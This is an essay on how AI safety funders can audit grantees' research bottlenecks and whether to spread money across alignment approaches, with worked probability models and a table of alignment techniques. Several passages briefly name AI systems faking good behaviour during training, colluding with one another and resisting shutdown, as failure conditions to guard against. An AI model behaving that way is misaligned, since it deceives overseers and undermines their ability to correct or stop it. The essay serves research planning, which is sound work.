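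The counts of papers cover only public output that the team found and thought relevant. The team spent only about two hours on each entry and admits that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". *Methodology*, an accompanying page, explains that people and papers can appear under several agendas, so adding up the columns doesn't give totals for the field. The review also omits policy work and doesn't total public funding.

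The staff estimates are very rough. AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm, has 22 papers and between 5 and 50 staff, or 0.4 to 4.4 papers per person. The number of people working on control could double in a year and still be within that range. Many agendas have no staff estimate. The review also puts safety teams at under 5 percent of staff at each of five large AI companies. This is evidence about the companies' priorities, but it doesn't show that hiring more safety staff is the best way to get more safety research from them.

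Comparing one year's map with the next is even harder. The review has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The *Methodology* page puts the field's growth at around 20 percent a year, which would have taken 300 links to only 360. Most of the increase must have come from something else, and the team says it looked harder, collecting more than 3,000 candidate links with the help of software. It also reorganised the categories, which it considers specific to 2025. If an agenda appears to have shrunk, some of its papers may have moved to a new category.

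Michael Dickens wrote another map for the think tank Rethink Priorities, covering 34 areas of work and 77 organisations. Its summary recommends repeated, fast scans of the field to find where the next dollar or full-time employee would most reduce risk. That is the right question, but a list of existing work isn't enough to answer it. An agenda with three people working on it may be neglected, or nobody else may be able to think of anything useful to do there. To tell which, a mapmaker would have to collect rejected proposals and abandoned projects as well as finished papers.

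Maps are still worth having because they can show a funder that everyone it interviews works on the same few agendas, and they help it find groups to include.

### Giving a group more and seeing what happens

The most convincing way to find out whether an input limits research is to provide more of it. Suppose a funder thinks its grantees lack supervision. It could pick half of them at random, pay for a part-time research manager at each for six months, and give the other half the same amount in cash to spend as they like. At the end, reviewers who don't know which group got what would judge the work. The funder would also ask both groups what was limiting their work now.

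Without the cash, a difference in output would show only that groups do more with more resources. Asking about the next obstacle matters because the first manager may have moved the bottleneck, in which case a second manager would achieve much less.

Ten groups are too few to show clearly whether a change affects the number of projects finished. If groups normally complete four projects in six months, with a standard deviation of 1.5, comparing five groups with five others would reliably detect only differences of about three projects or more. That is a 75 percent increase in output, and almost nothing a funder can buy will achieve that in six months. With 50 groups on each side, the detectable difference falls to about 0.85 projects. A small funder should therefore also measure something that happens more often and changes sooner, such as how many days each result waits for a senior person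 to read it. It could also combine its results with those of other funders.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of this kind that measured research output in AI safety. Some changes come close to natural experiments. The Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *MATS Summer 2026 Fellowship* listing gives a compute budget of $12,000 for 12 weeks, or $1,000 a week. For the autumn, MATS offered $8,000 a month, about $1,850 a week. If the listing is right, fellows' weekly compute budget rose by about 85 percent between two consecutive cohorts.

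The autumn programme is also two weeks shorter and has two new tracks, and its fellows will have newer models, so comparing the two cohorts' papers couldn't isolate the effect of compute. MATS could get a far better answer by randomly assigning compute budgets within a cohort. With 60 fellows on the old budget and 60 on the new one, it could detect a difference of about half a standard deviation in whatever it measured. It now runs three fellowships a year, so the evidence could accumulate fairly quickly.

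Kairos plans to hire research managers for SPAR, mainly to support newer or less experienced mentors. Comparing mentors who have a manager with mentors who don't would make the managers look less useful than they are, since they will be helping the mentors who most need help. If Kairos can't hire enough managers for every eligible mentor at first, it could assign them at random to make the comparison fairer.

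Auditors could also use MATS's waiting list to estimate roughly how much a supervised place adds. In each team, the last person to get an offer and the first to miss out were probably quite similar, so auditors could compare what they achieve over the following year. Some people on the waiting list will find places elsewhere, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

MATS's existing outcome data can't be used this way. Its 2025 alumni survey had 123 respondents and no comparison group, and MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer. Among respondents from one recent cohort, 75 percent had published something since the programme, compared with 33 percent of those from two cohorts later. The later group had had less time to publish, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the programme got worse.

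The survey also asked alumni how MATS had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skill, with 32 mentions, followed by stronger CVs (30), professional connections (24) and mentors' references (21). MATS nevertheless concludes that connections and credentials mattered most. Skill ranks first if the other three answers are counted separately and second if they are combined, which is a good reason to settle the categories before collecting the data.

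### How often to look

MATS carried out its two studies of hiring needs about 18 months apart. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(t/d)

If AI models' time horizon doubles every four months, slightly faster than METR's estimate of every 131 days, it grows about 23-fold in 18 months but only 1.7-fold in three months.

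Bottlenecks don't change in proportion to this number. The supply of experienced supervisors, for example, changes slowly whatever happens to AI. But an 18-month gap between audits is long enough for a group to adopt coding agents, run out of chips, buy more and then run out of supervisors without an auditor noticing.

How often to audit depends on the cost of an audit and the cost of funding the wrong input. Suppose an audit of ten grantees costs $12,000, including respondents' time. Each grantee's bottleneck changes at random, once a year on average. Until the funder notices a change, it wastes $3,000 a month on the wrong input for that grantee.

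| Time between audits | Cost of audits per month | Waste per month | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | $12,000 | $1,200 | $13,200 |
| 3 months | $4,000 | $3,500 | $7,500 |
| 6 months | $2,000 | $6,400 | $8,400 |
| 12 months | $1,000 | $11,000 | $12,000 |
| 18 months | $700 | $14,500 | $15,100 |

As long as the interval is short compared with the time between moves, the best interval is roughly

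T = √(2C/(nmL))

where C is the cost of an audit, n is the number of grantees, m is how often each one's bottleneck moves per month, and L is the monthly waste. Here that gives about three months. Because of the square root, the answer is fairly robust. An audit that cost four times as much would still be worth doing about every six months.

The inputs are guesses, and the calculation assumes that an audit always finds the new bottleneck and that the funder can act at once. Frequent audits can still be useful when the funder acts slowly, but a remedy may arrive after the bottleneck has moved again. For example, a funder that needs six months to find a research manager has to predict what its grantees will be short of by then.

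Some things are worth checking more often than others. Chip prices can change from month to month and take minutes to look up. Long interviews about careers and hiring probably need repeating only once a year. An event such as a major model release or a company's withdrawal of access can justify a few phone calls straight away.

### A quarterly audit of ten groups

Suppose that the funder supports ten research groups and has $400,000 a quarter to spend on whatever they need most. One of its junior staff acts as the auditor. In the first week, the auditor collects records from someone in operations at each group. These cover how long results waited for review, how long jobs waited for chips, posts still open, spending against plan, requests for model access, and prices paid. In the second week, the auditor talks to the head of each group for up to an hour and asks:

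1. Which useful project did you delay or drop last quarter, and what was it waiting for?
2. What did you have more of than you could use?
3. What did you do to get round a shortage?
4. If we gave you $25,000 for compute or $25,000 for help with supervision, which would you take, and what would you finish that you otherwise wouldn't?
5. Once you had that, what would stop you next?

Most of these questions are about particular projects and choices, because people tend to be better at remembering what happened to a project than at ranking shortages in general. The auditor uses the same wording every quarter. The results for four of the groups might look like this.

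| Group | Its head's answer | The records | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Compute | Jobs wait 2 days for chips; 30 finished runs have waited 3 weeks for review | Supervision |
| B | Researchers | Post open for 7 months; 2 finalists took other jobs while waiting for an offer | Slow hiring |
| C | Model access | No reply from the company for 10 weeks; staff and chips idle | Model access |
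| D | Compute | Jobs wait 9 days; someone reviews results within 2 days | Compute |

Of the other six groups, say that three lack supervision, two lack compute, and one can't name a project it would take on with more resources. That last group may need time to think of a project, and extra staff would only make it busier.

The funder needs to write down its decision rule before seeing the results. It could spend up to $25,000 on a group immediately if the group head's account and at least one record agree and it can stop the spending within a quarter. Commitments that are larger or take longer to end, such as a permanent job, would need the same finding from a second method or the next audit. If four or more groups share a bottleneck, the funder would look for a shared remedy. If the evidence conflicts, it would give the group unrestricted money or wait.

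Under this rule, D and the two other groups short of compute can buy it at once. B doesn't need money for another researcher, but it might accept help in making offers faster. The funder can't buy access for C, but it can ask the company on C's behalf or pay to redo part of the project on an open model. Four groups need supervision, so the funder looks for a research manager they could share. If the manager has time for only two, the funder can draw lots to choose them and give the other two the same value in cash. Four groups are too few to prove anything, but a funder that does this whenever help is short will build up evidence at almost no extra cost.

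Before closing the audit, the auditor writes down what will limit each group next quarter, with probabilities. For D, this might be 50 percent compute, 35 percent supervision, 10 percent access and 5 percent engineering. When the next audit is complete, the forecast gets a Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome (1 for the input that turned out to be the bottleneck, 0 for the others). A lower score is better. If D's bottleneck moves to supervision, the score is

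0.5² + (1 − 0.35)² + 0.1² + 0.05² = 0.685

If it stays with compute, the score is 0.385.

These scores mean little until the funder compares them with those of a simple baseline forecast. If bottlenecks change about once a year, nearly 80 percent of groups will have the same one next quarter. A baseline that always gives 79 percent to last quarter's bottleneck and 7 percent to each of the others would score 0.06 when the bottleneck stays the same and 1.50 when it changes. If the auditor's average score over 40 forecasts a year isn't lower than the baseline's, the funder should stop paying for remedies in advance based on the forecasts. Someone other than the forecaster should decide what each group's bottleneck turned out to be, because a forecaster is tempted to find what they predicted.

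The funder should also check its spending against its predictions. When it pays for D's compute, it writes down what it expects, perhaps that jobs will wait less than three days and that D will finish one more project by the end of June. If the wait falls but D finishes nothing extra, either compute wasn't the main bottleneck or something else became the bottleneck almost immediately.

### Senior time, strategic answers and noise

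An audit takes time from the people the field is short of, in this example one hour a quarter from the head of each group. The three-input group with six supervisor-weeks has about 240 hours of supervision a quarter, so an hour is 0.4 percent of the total, or a fortieth of the supervision one project needs. The audit is worth the hour if it helps the group use the rest even slightly better.

The $12,000 mentioned earlier would cover 10 hours from heads of groups at $300 an hour, 20 hours from operations staff and 60 from the auditor at $75, and 6 hours from a grantmaker at $500. (The higher rates reflect how scarce those people are, not their pay.) The objection is stronger when a group has five funders and each wants its own audit. The funders should share one, with the group's permission. Small groups that keep few records shouldn't have to start keeping more just for an audit.

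Grantees also have a reason to name whatever the funder likes to pay for. If long queues bring in more compute, some researchers will submit jobs early to lengthen the queue, perhaps without thinking of it as dishonest. The fourth question reduces the incentive to exaggerate because it offers a choice between two things of equal value. The funder can also give each group a fixed sum to spend on any input, then see what it buys. A group that complains about compute but spends the money on a research manager has shown that it values the manager more. This doesn't work for access that nobody will sell.

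It also helps if the auditor has no say over whether a group's main grant continues. Otherwise, few group leaders will admit that 30 results have gone unread for three weeks. The auditor can also check past answers. If a group has twice got what it asked for and still hasn't finished more work, it deserves harder questions the third time.

Noise is the most serious of the three problems. If each group's bottleneck changes about once a year, 2.2 of the ten groups will have a new one in a typical quarter. If last quarter's findings were right and the audit identifies each group's bottleneck correctly 80 percent of the time, it will catch about 1.8 of the real changes. But it will also report a change at about 1.6 of the 7.8 groups that have not changed, so only slightly more than half of the changes it reports will be real.

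A funder that reacted to every reported change would keep starting and stopping funding, which is hard on grantees trying to hire. If the auditor rechecks each reported change by a different method that is also right 80 percent of the time, about 1.4 real changes and 0.3 false ones remain, so 82 percent of the remaining changes are real. This assumes the two methods make independent mistakes. Two interviews with the same person wouldn't meet this assumption, but an interview and the group's job logs might come close.

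The recheck also rejects some real changes, and the affected groups have to wait for the next audit. That delay probably isn't worth it for a month of extra compute, because the funder can buy the compute and see whether the group uses it. But if the request is for a new salaried post, waiting another three months is usually better than hiring the wrong person.

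## The argument for funding without committing to one research approach

A funder can learn from an audit that four of the ten groups it funds lack supervision, but not whether those groups are working on the right problem. Researchers in interpretability, scalable oversight and alignment theory make different assumptions about how AI systems might cause harm and what would prevent it. The funder has to decide whether to back only the approach it finds most promising or consider good work in any approach.

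An *approach-agnostic funder* selects projects on quality and need, without requiring them to follow one research approach. Quality covers how much a project would reveal and how likely the team is to carry it out well. Need depends on what the project lacks and whether someone else would pay for it. The funder can still have opinions about approaches, but it will support a strong proposal from one it doubts and reallocate its money when the evidence changes.

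An approach-agnostic funder still rejects every badly designed proposal, whichever approach it takes, even if that means rejecting 70 out of 100.

Leaving the choice to somebody else is also different from funding without committing to one approach. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund has more than £27 million and supports work in subjects from cryptography to cognitive science, typically with £50,000 to £1 million per project. OpenAI left the fund's selection process unchanged. A donor who defers in this way supports whatever mix of approaches the selectors prefer, so its funding is only as neutral as their choices.

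A funder might diversify by quota, for example by giving each of three approaches a third of the money. If one approach has few good projects, the funder has to spend the rest of that third on weak ones. An approach-agnostic funder has no fixed shares, so it could put all its money into one approach for a year if it found the best unfunded projects there.

### The argument and its history

The case for approach-agnostic funding has five premises:

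1. Nobody knows which approach will work.
2. Each approach has diminishing returns, so the tenth million dollars spent on it achieves less than the first.
3. The approaches wouldn't all fail together.
4. The scarce input changes as AI systems improve, so a commitment made today can fund the wrong thing tomorrow.
5. Switching is costly, so a field that has worked on only one approach can't quickly build up another.

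If all this is true, funders should usually support several approaches and stay free to change the balance between them.

Krakovna (2017) made an early version of the argument in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*. She proposed that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions about future AI. For example, researchers can learn a lot by testing current systems if future ones resemble them, but mathematical work from first principles may be more useful if they don't. Krakovna thought the controversial mathematical work done by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was quite useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

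On this view, a funder should give more weight to a project's assumptions than to its research area. Funding two teams in different areas adds little variety if the work of both depends on future AI resembling today's.

OpenAI gave similar reasons for its grant. It said that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable" and asked researchers outside the companies for foundational and "uncorrelated" work that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems. OpenAI puts much of its own alignment effort into methods meant to keep pace with its models, so the grant is a small hedge in case those methods fail.

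For historical support, *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) cites the rival programmes that uncovered the gene-editing system CRISPR and the competing models that revealed the structure of DNA. But these are famous successes, and parallel programmes that wasted money are rarely remembered. The examples therefore show that competition between methods can work, but not how often it does.

### Which approach is right?

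One of Krakovna's examples shows how hard it is to predict which methods will matter. She compared two ways of giving an AI system a goal and recommended working on both. Researchers could define a concept directly, as in one attempt to define "low impact" using about 20 billion variables that describe the world, or they could let the system learn the concept from people's feedback, as in an experiment that taught one to do a backflip.

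Learning from human feedback has since become a standard part of training language models. A funder that committed to direct definitions in 2017 would have missed it. This is a single case, picked with hindsight, and nobody yet knows whether human feedback will keep much more capable systems safe.

A funder who is uncertain which approach will work may still have good evidence that one is far more promising than the rest. In that case, uncertainty is not a good reason to support the others. The argument therefore needs to specify how far ahead the leading approach must be before a funder should back it alone. That depends on how quickly returns diminish as an approach receives more funding.

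### Dividing ten units of money

Suppose that exactly one of three approaches is right, and a funder thinks the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It has 10 units of money. Money spent on a wrong approach achieves nothing, while *x* units spent on the right one succeed with probability

1 − e^(−x/4)

The first unit gives the right approach a 22 percent chance of success, but the tenth adds only 2.3 percentage points. If the funder spends *a*, *b* and *c* units on the three approaches, its overall chance of success is

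0.5(1 − e^(−a/4)) + 0.3(1 − e^(−b/4)) + 0.2(1 − e^(−c/4))

The best split is the one where a little more money would add the same amount wherever the funder spent it, which means that

0.5e^(−a/4) = 0.3e^(−b/4) = 0.2e^(−c/4)

Since the three amounts add up to 10, *a* is about 5.2, *b* is 3.2 and *c* is 1.6.

| Units for each approach | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 10, 0, 0 | 46% |
| 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 | 57% |
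| 5, 3, 2 | 59% |
| 5.2, 3.2, 1.6 | 59% |

Spreading the money raises the chance of success by 13 points compared with funding only the most probable approach. The exact split matters much less, since dividing the money in proportion to the probabilities (5, 3 and 2) is almost as good as the best split. This helps because a funder's probabilities will be rough.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, analysed the same problem for scientists choosing between two methods. With *N* workers and returns of the form p(1 − e^(−kn)), he found that the community should use both methods as long as

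ln p₁ − ln p₂ < kN

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the chances that each method would succeed with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly a method's chance of success rises with effort. In the funder's example, *k* is 1/4 and *N* is 10, so the favourite should get everything only if it is more than e^2.5 (about 12) times as likely to succeed as the next approach.

An approach-agnostic funder would concentrate its funding if one approach were much more likely to be right than the others. If the probabilities were 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the favourite would be 18 times as likely as either rival, and putting all 10 units into it would succeed 83 percent of the time. An equal split would succeed only 57 percent of the time, because the right approach would get only 3.3 units.

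A small total budget is also a reason to concentrate funding. The first two units should all go to the favourite, and the least likely approach should get nothing until the total passes 5.3. These totals include other funders' money, so a funder's own small budget isn't a reason to back the favourite in a well-funded field.

There may also be no right approach. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes that position in its title and calls for scrutiny of the opportunity costs of particular technical approaches. Suppose the funder thinks there is a 40 percent chance that all three will fail, and reduces the other probabilities in proportion. The chance of success falls to 36 percent with the best split and 28 percent if the funder backs only its favourite. The best split stays the same, but the funder now has more reason to spend some of its money on something else, such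 as work to slow AI development.

### When a little money achieves nothing

The strongest objection to assuming diminishing returns is that some research needs a critical mass. A team may need several engineers, many chips and a few years before it produces anything useful.

Suppose that each approach achieves nothing with less than 6 units and, if it is right, has a 90 percent chance of success with 6 or more. The split of 5.2, 3.2 and 1.6, which was best before, now has no chance of success because no approach gets 6 units. Putting all the money into the favourite has a 45 percent chance.

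Kitcher also considered methods that need a critical mass of workers, using a curve that rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If each method needs less than half of the available workers to reach its full potential, the community should support both. If a method needs all of them, everybody should work on the better one. In between, it may still be best to divide the workers.

The answer therefore depends on how many approaches the field can fund up to the threshold. With 12 units, it could fund the two approaches most likely to succeed and have a 72 percent chance of success. With 18 units, it could fund all three and have a 90 percent chance. A funder that faces thresholds should bring as many approaches up to the threshold as it can afford, instead of giving a little to each.

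Thresholds also differ between approaches. A theorist can start with a salary and a desk, but a proposal to train a new kind of AI system needs a lot of compute before anyone can tell whether it works. Suppose only the least likely of the three approaches has the 6-unit threshold. If the funder pays for it anyway and divides the remaining 4 units between the other two, the funder's chance of success is 51 percent. If the funder leaves that approach out, the chance is 58 percent, only slightly below the original 59. So an approach-agnostic funder can have good reason to reject an entire approach that it can't afford to support properly.

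### Approaches that fail together

Spreading money across approaches helps much less if they share the same weaknesses. Suppose three approaches each have a 30 percent chance of working. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 66 percent. But suppose all three assume that tests on today's models reveal how later models will behave. If that assumption has a 60 percent chance of being true, and each approach independently has a 50 percent chance of working when it is, each still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls to 52.5 percent. If the approaches always succeed or fail together, that chance is 30 percent.

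Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, tried to find out how much seven alignment techniques have in common. They checked each technique against seven conditions that could make it fail:

- Developers are unwilling to pay what the technique costs, including any loss of performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour.
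- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training, for example to write insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models apply what they learned in alignment training in dangerous ways.

The table counts the conditions that Dung and Mai's summary marks as a problem for each technique.

| Technique | How it works | Problems | Unclear |
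| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | People's ratings steer training | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | An AI system does the rating, using written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue and a person judges | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter a model's internal patterns | 2 | 0 |
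| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but has no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for AI systems, which then learn from the result | 2 | 0 |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six problems, and human feedback has all of them except collusion. Funding all three would look diversified but would leave a funder exposed to nearly the same risks as funding one. Debate and representation engineering share only one problem, dangerous generalisation, so they are a much better pair if researchers can combine them.

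Dung and Mai acknowledge that these ratings are exploratory judgements. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, which may well fail for different reasons. In their table, they rate iterated amplification as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. The least risky techniques also reduced performance the most, which makes companies unlikely to adopt them.

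Low correlation matters even more when developers use techniques together as layers of protection. Dung and Mai consider ten techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the nine extra techniques add no protection.

Correlation between the approaches can also reverse the result for the funder with 10 units. The example assumed that exactly one approach was right, which favours spreading. Suppose instead that the second approach is right only if the favourite is, and the third only if both of the others are. The probabilities are still 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and money spent on any right approach is equally useful. Backing the favourite alone still succeeds 46 percent of the time, but the split of 5.2, 3.2 and 1.6 now succeeds only 42 percent. The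 alternatives are worth funding here only if they could work when the favourite doesn't.

A funder should ask each applicant what would have to be true for the project to matter, and compare the answers with those of the groups it already supports. This is a more practical version of Krakovna's test. A funder who uses it will sometimes choose a mediocre-looking approach with unusual assumptions over a slightly better one that resembles the projects it already funds.

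### When the scarce input changes

Research approaches need different inputs, so a change in what is scarce affects some far more than others. Suppose a fund promises interpretability researchers $5 million a year for three years. At the start, each million can produce four useful results in interpretability or three in alignment theory. A year later, AI companies stop giving outsiders access to their models' weights, and each million produces only two interpretability results. The fund now gets 10 results a year for money that could have produced about 15 in alignment theory, if there were enough theorists to spend it.

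A funder committed to one approach can deal with most shortages by changing what it buys. If its groups run short of supervision, it can pay for research managers instead of engineers, and if they lose access to closed models, it can pay for chips to run open ones. Changing bottlenecks are therefore mainly a reason to avoid long commitments to particular inputs, which a specialised funder can do as easily as any other.

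A shortage is a reason to avoid committing to one research approach only when that approach has no good way around it. Examples include studying a particular company's newest model without access to it, or running a study that needs months of recruitment when the models change every few weeks. The argument from shortages is therefore weaker than it first appears, though it still gives some support for keeping the ability to move money between approaches.

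### The cost of switching

Changing research direction is expensive, so a field that puts everyone on the favoured approach cannot easily move them all if it fails. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health to estimate how much money it takes to make scientists change direction, and found that even a small change of topic required substantial funding. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) discusses a study which found that research has less impact the further scientists move from their past work. The evaluator praised the data but thought the benefits of moving and other explanations for the finding, such as the timing of rewards, deserved more attention.

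Researchers lose a lot by changing subject, which could also be an argument for commitment. Perhaps a funder should let them specialise and stop trying to adjust the mix. According to *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023), enforcing diversity can waste effort when circumstances are stable, which partly supports this objection. But in the paper's study of physicists' careers, those with more varied knowledge and collaborators changed their research interests more, which suggests that variety helps people adapt.

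A funder can change its mix of approaches without asking any researcher to switch, by letting some grants end and giving the money to people who already work on another approach. This works only if such people exist, which is a good reason to keep funding several approaches. Researchers should work on what they find promising, and a theorist who takes up interpretability just to fill a gap in a funder's portfolio will probably do it badly.

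Sometimes too few people work on an approach that has become important, and others have to retrain. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, stresses planned training and recruitment because moving scientists from one method to another is so hard. According to Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, virtually no major science funder gave scientists money just to change their laboratory's focus. A safety funder could offer six months' salary for this, without expecting a paper at the end. This may be worthwhile, since Myers's NIH study suggests that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the grants' extra cost.

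### Keeping the option to switch

So far, the funder with 10 units has spent them all at once. It could do better by spending a little, seeing what happens and then deciding how to spend the rest. The extra value of being able to decide later is called *option value*.

Suppose the funder first spends one unit on a pilot in each of the three approaches, and the pilots show which one is right. It then puts the remaining 7 units into that approach, for a total of 8, and has an 86 percent chance of success, compared with 59 percent for the best fixed split. If the pilots reveal nothing, the funder can add 4.2, 2.2 and 0.6 units to reach the best fixed split, so it loses nothing by running them. If there is an even chance that the pilots will identify the right approach, the funder's overall chance of success is 73 percent.

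Switching costs reduce this advantage but don't remove it. Suppose retraining and delay use up half of the remaining 7 units. The right approach then gets 4.5 units in total and succeeds 68 percent of the time, which is still better than 59 percent.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, studied this kind of decision for the US Air Force. He thought developing competing designs in parallel made most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, it was very unclear which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. According to the paper's summary, it also helps if early work can greatly reduce the uncertainty.

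AI safety clearly meets the conditions about large advances and uncertainty, and early projects are cheap compared with a mature research programme. It is less clear that early work reduces the uncertainty. A few months of experiments can show whether an interpretability method finds hidden objectives in small models, but not whether it will work on systems nobody has built yet.

Early results can also mislead. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents. Kitcher thinks science was better off because a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift, which turned out to be right. Moving all the remaining money to the apparent winner after the pilots is better than the fixed split only if the pilots identify the right approach at least 58 percent of the time. If they are less reliable, the funder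 should move only some of its money and keep the other approaches going.

Pilots can also help when research needs a critical mass. If each approach needs 6 units, the funder can run three pilots and have 7 units left for one approach. If the pilots identify the right approach, the funder succeeds 90 percent of the time instead of 45. If they reveal nothing, which is quite likely for research that achieves nothing on a small scale, the funder can put the 7 units into its favourite approach and still succeed 45 percent of the time.

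A funder that stays free to switch research approaches makes it harder for grantees to hire and plan, but it can reduce this problem by staggering its commitments. If it makes three-year grants and a third of them end each year, it can redirect a third of its money annually without ending any grant early. It can also hold some money in reserve, or keep a small group working on an approach that may be needed later. Dung and Mai give the example of training methods meant to produce AI systems that don't resist shutdown. Developers may not need these methods now, but would want them ready if resistance to shutdown became a serious problem.

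### Many specialised funders

The 59 percent chance of success depends on how much each approach gets, not who pays, so three specialised funders with 5.2, 3.2 and 1.6 units would achieve the same as one approach-agnostic funder with 10. The specialists might do better, because a grantmaker who works on one approach knows the people in that field and recognises weak proposals. If they got 20 percent more out of every unit, their combined chance of success would be 66 percent.

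Specialisation also saves grantmakers' time, which is scarce. A fund with one employee can't have expertise in all of alignment theory, interpretability and studies with human participants, so it may sensibly choose one of them.

Getting the right mix of specialists is difficult. If three funders independently choose the most promising approach, all of them will choose the same one, and the field's chance of success goes back to 46 percent. Kitcher tells a story about chemists who have two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. Each chemist sensibly chooses the method with the better chance, so nobody tries the other one, and they still haven't found the structure.

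Ambition can help spread effort across approaches. In Kitcher's model, chemists who want to win a prize have a reason to choose the less popular method, because they would share the prize with fewer rivals. With two methods that respond quickly to effort, the chemists divide roughly in proportion to the methods' chances of success. Funders who want credit for backing the winning approach early might spread out in a similar way. As the 5, 3 and 2 split showed, dividing in proportion can come very close to the best result.

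This fails when an approach needs a critical mass of researchers. One chemist who leaves the popular method can't achieve anything alone, so nobody leaves. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move a whole group at once. A large funder can do the same for a neglected approach by paying for an entire team. Ten small donors acting separately would find that hard.

An approach-agnostic funder can also correct the mix that other funders have produced. Suppose specialists have already given 8 units to the favourite and nothing to the other two approaches. A new funder with 2 units should give about 1.8 to the second approach and 0.2 to the third, which raises the field's chance of success to 55 percent, compared with 46 percent if it gave both units to the favourite. Nearly all of its money would then go to one approach that it thinks is probably wrong, so an outsider couldn't tell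 from its grants that it was agnostic.

Large funders have reasons to welcome others who disagree with them. Coefficient Giving wants new donors partly because they can correct its blind spots. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, for example, was funding technical safety work before Coefficient expanded its own grants in 2025. But separate funds don't necessarily make independent judgments. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that its totals count some money more than once because funders give to one another. Funds with the same donors, advisers and selection method may also make the same mistakes.

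### Can a funder judge quality without taking sides?

A critic could say that funders can't stay neutral between approaches, because nobody can judge a project's quality without a view on its approach. Suppose a theorist proposes to prove that a certain kind of idealised agent would accept being shut down. A reviewer who believes that future AI will be nothing like that agent will think the project worthless, however good the mathematics is.

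This objection is partly right. A funder has to judge both how well a project would answer its own question and how likely the answer is to matter. In the example with 10 units, the probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are the second judgement, and the funder could not have divided its money without them. A funder can have opinions and still fund agnostically, as long as it keeps the two judgements separate. For example, a reviewer can score the proof as excellent and give its assumptions a 10 percent chance of holding. The funder can then compare the proof with a mediocre project whose assumptions are more likely to hold, and revise the 10 percent later without reviewing the mathematics again.

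Some standards apply to almost any approach. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that researchers bluntly state the conditions under which each result holds. They should also record each modelling choice, examine worst cases and regularly check whether their forecasts were accurate. A funder could ask this of both theorists and experimenters. But these standards show more about how careful research is than how important it is, and they may suit some approaches better than others. The forecasts of a team that runs weekly experiments are much easier to check than those of someone working on a definition for two years.

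Reviewers who agree with one another are a bigger danger, because they can commit a funder to one approach without noticing, even when its policy is not to favor any. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) warns that if competition for grants makes researchers' views more alike, whole fields become more prone to blind spots. It also cites a British study in which most of the country's most influential health scientists had no funding from its three top public and charity funders. This suggests that good researchers can fall outside a few funders' preferences, though it doesn't prove that the funders chose badly, since the scientists may have had money from elsewhere.

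Choosing reviewers with different views should help. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of Kitcher's model and its successors, finds that many of the benefits of dividing up research come from differences among the people involved. Reviewers who work within an approach are best placed to judge whether the work is competent, but they have an interest in saying that it matters. A funder could ask them about competence and ask a mixed panel whether the work matters.

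Krakovna suggested another remedy, which is to reject the poor proposals and choose among the rest by lottery. Suppose 40 proposals pass the quality check, 24 of them in interpretability, and the funder can afford 20. Reviewers who like interpretability might choose 18 from that area, while a lottery would choose about 12. But the lottery ignores what reviewers know about which of the 40 are best. It makes most sense when reviewers can't easily rank the remaining proposals, and a funder could use it for only part of its budget.

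Some approaches may do harm, and choosing projects for their good methods or by lottery won't prevent that. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that part of today's alignment funding also makes AI systems more capable, and that funders don't measure how much. For example, a technique for detecting jailbreaks may help people write better ones. There is no agreed test for when interpretability research helps safety more than capabilities. An approach-agnostic funder should therefore ask every applicant who else could use the result, and may have to reject excellent work because of the answer.

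## How funders spread their support in practice

Most of the larger AI safety funders support more than one approach. They differ mainly in who chooses the projects. One funder publishes a list of topics and invites applications, another combines the judgements of a panel, and a third gives money to individuals who each decide alone which projects to support. Each procedure can introduce a preference for some approaches at a different point, sometimes before anyone has read a proposal.

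### Open calls with favourites

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months, or much more if the applications were good enough (Open Philanthropy, *A Call for AI Safety Research*, 2025). Applicants began with a 300-word summary, and the funder aimed to tell them within two weeks whether it wanted a full proposal. A small grant then needed little more than a short video call. The funder planned for most grants to be between $50,000 and $5 million, for anything from model use to a new organisation.

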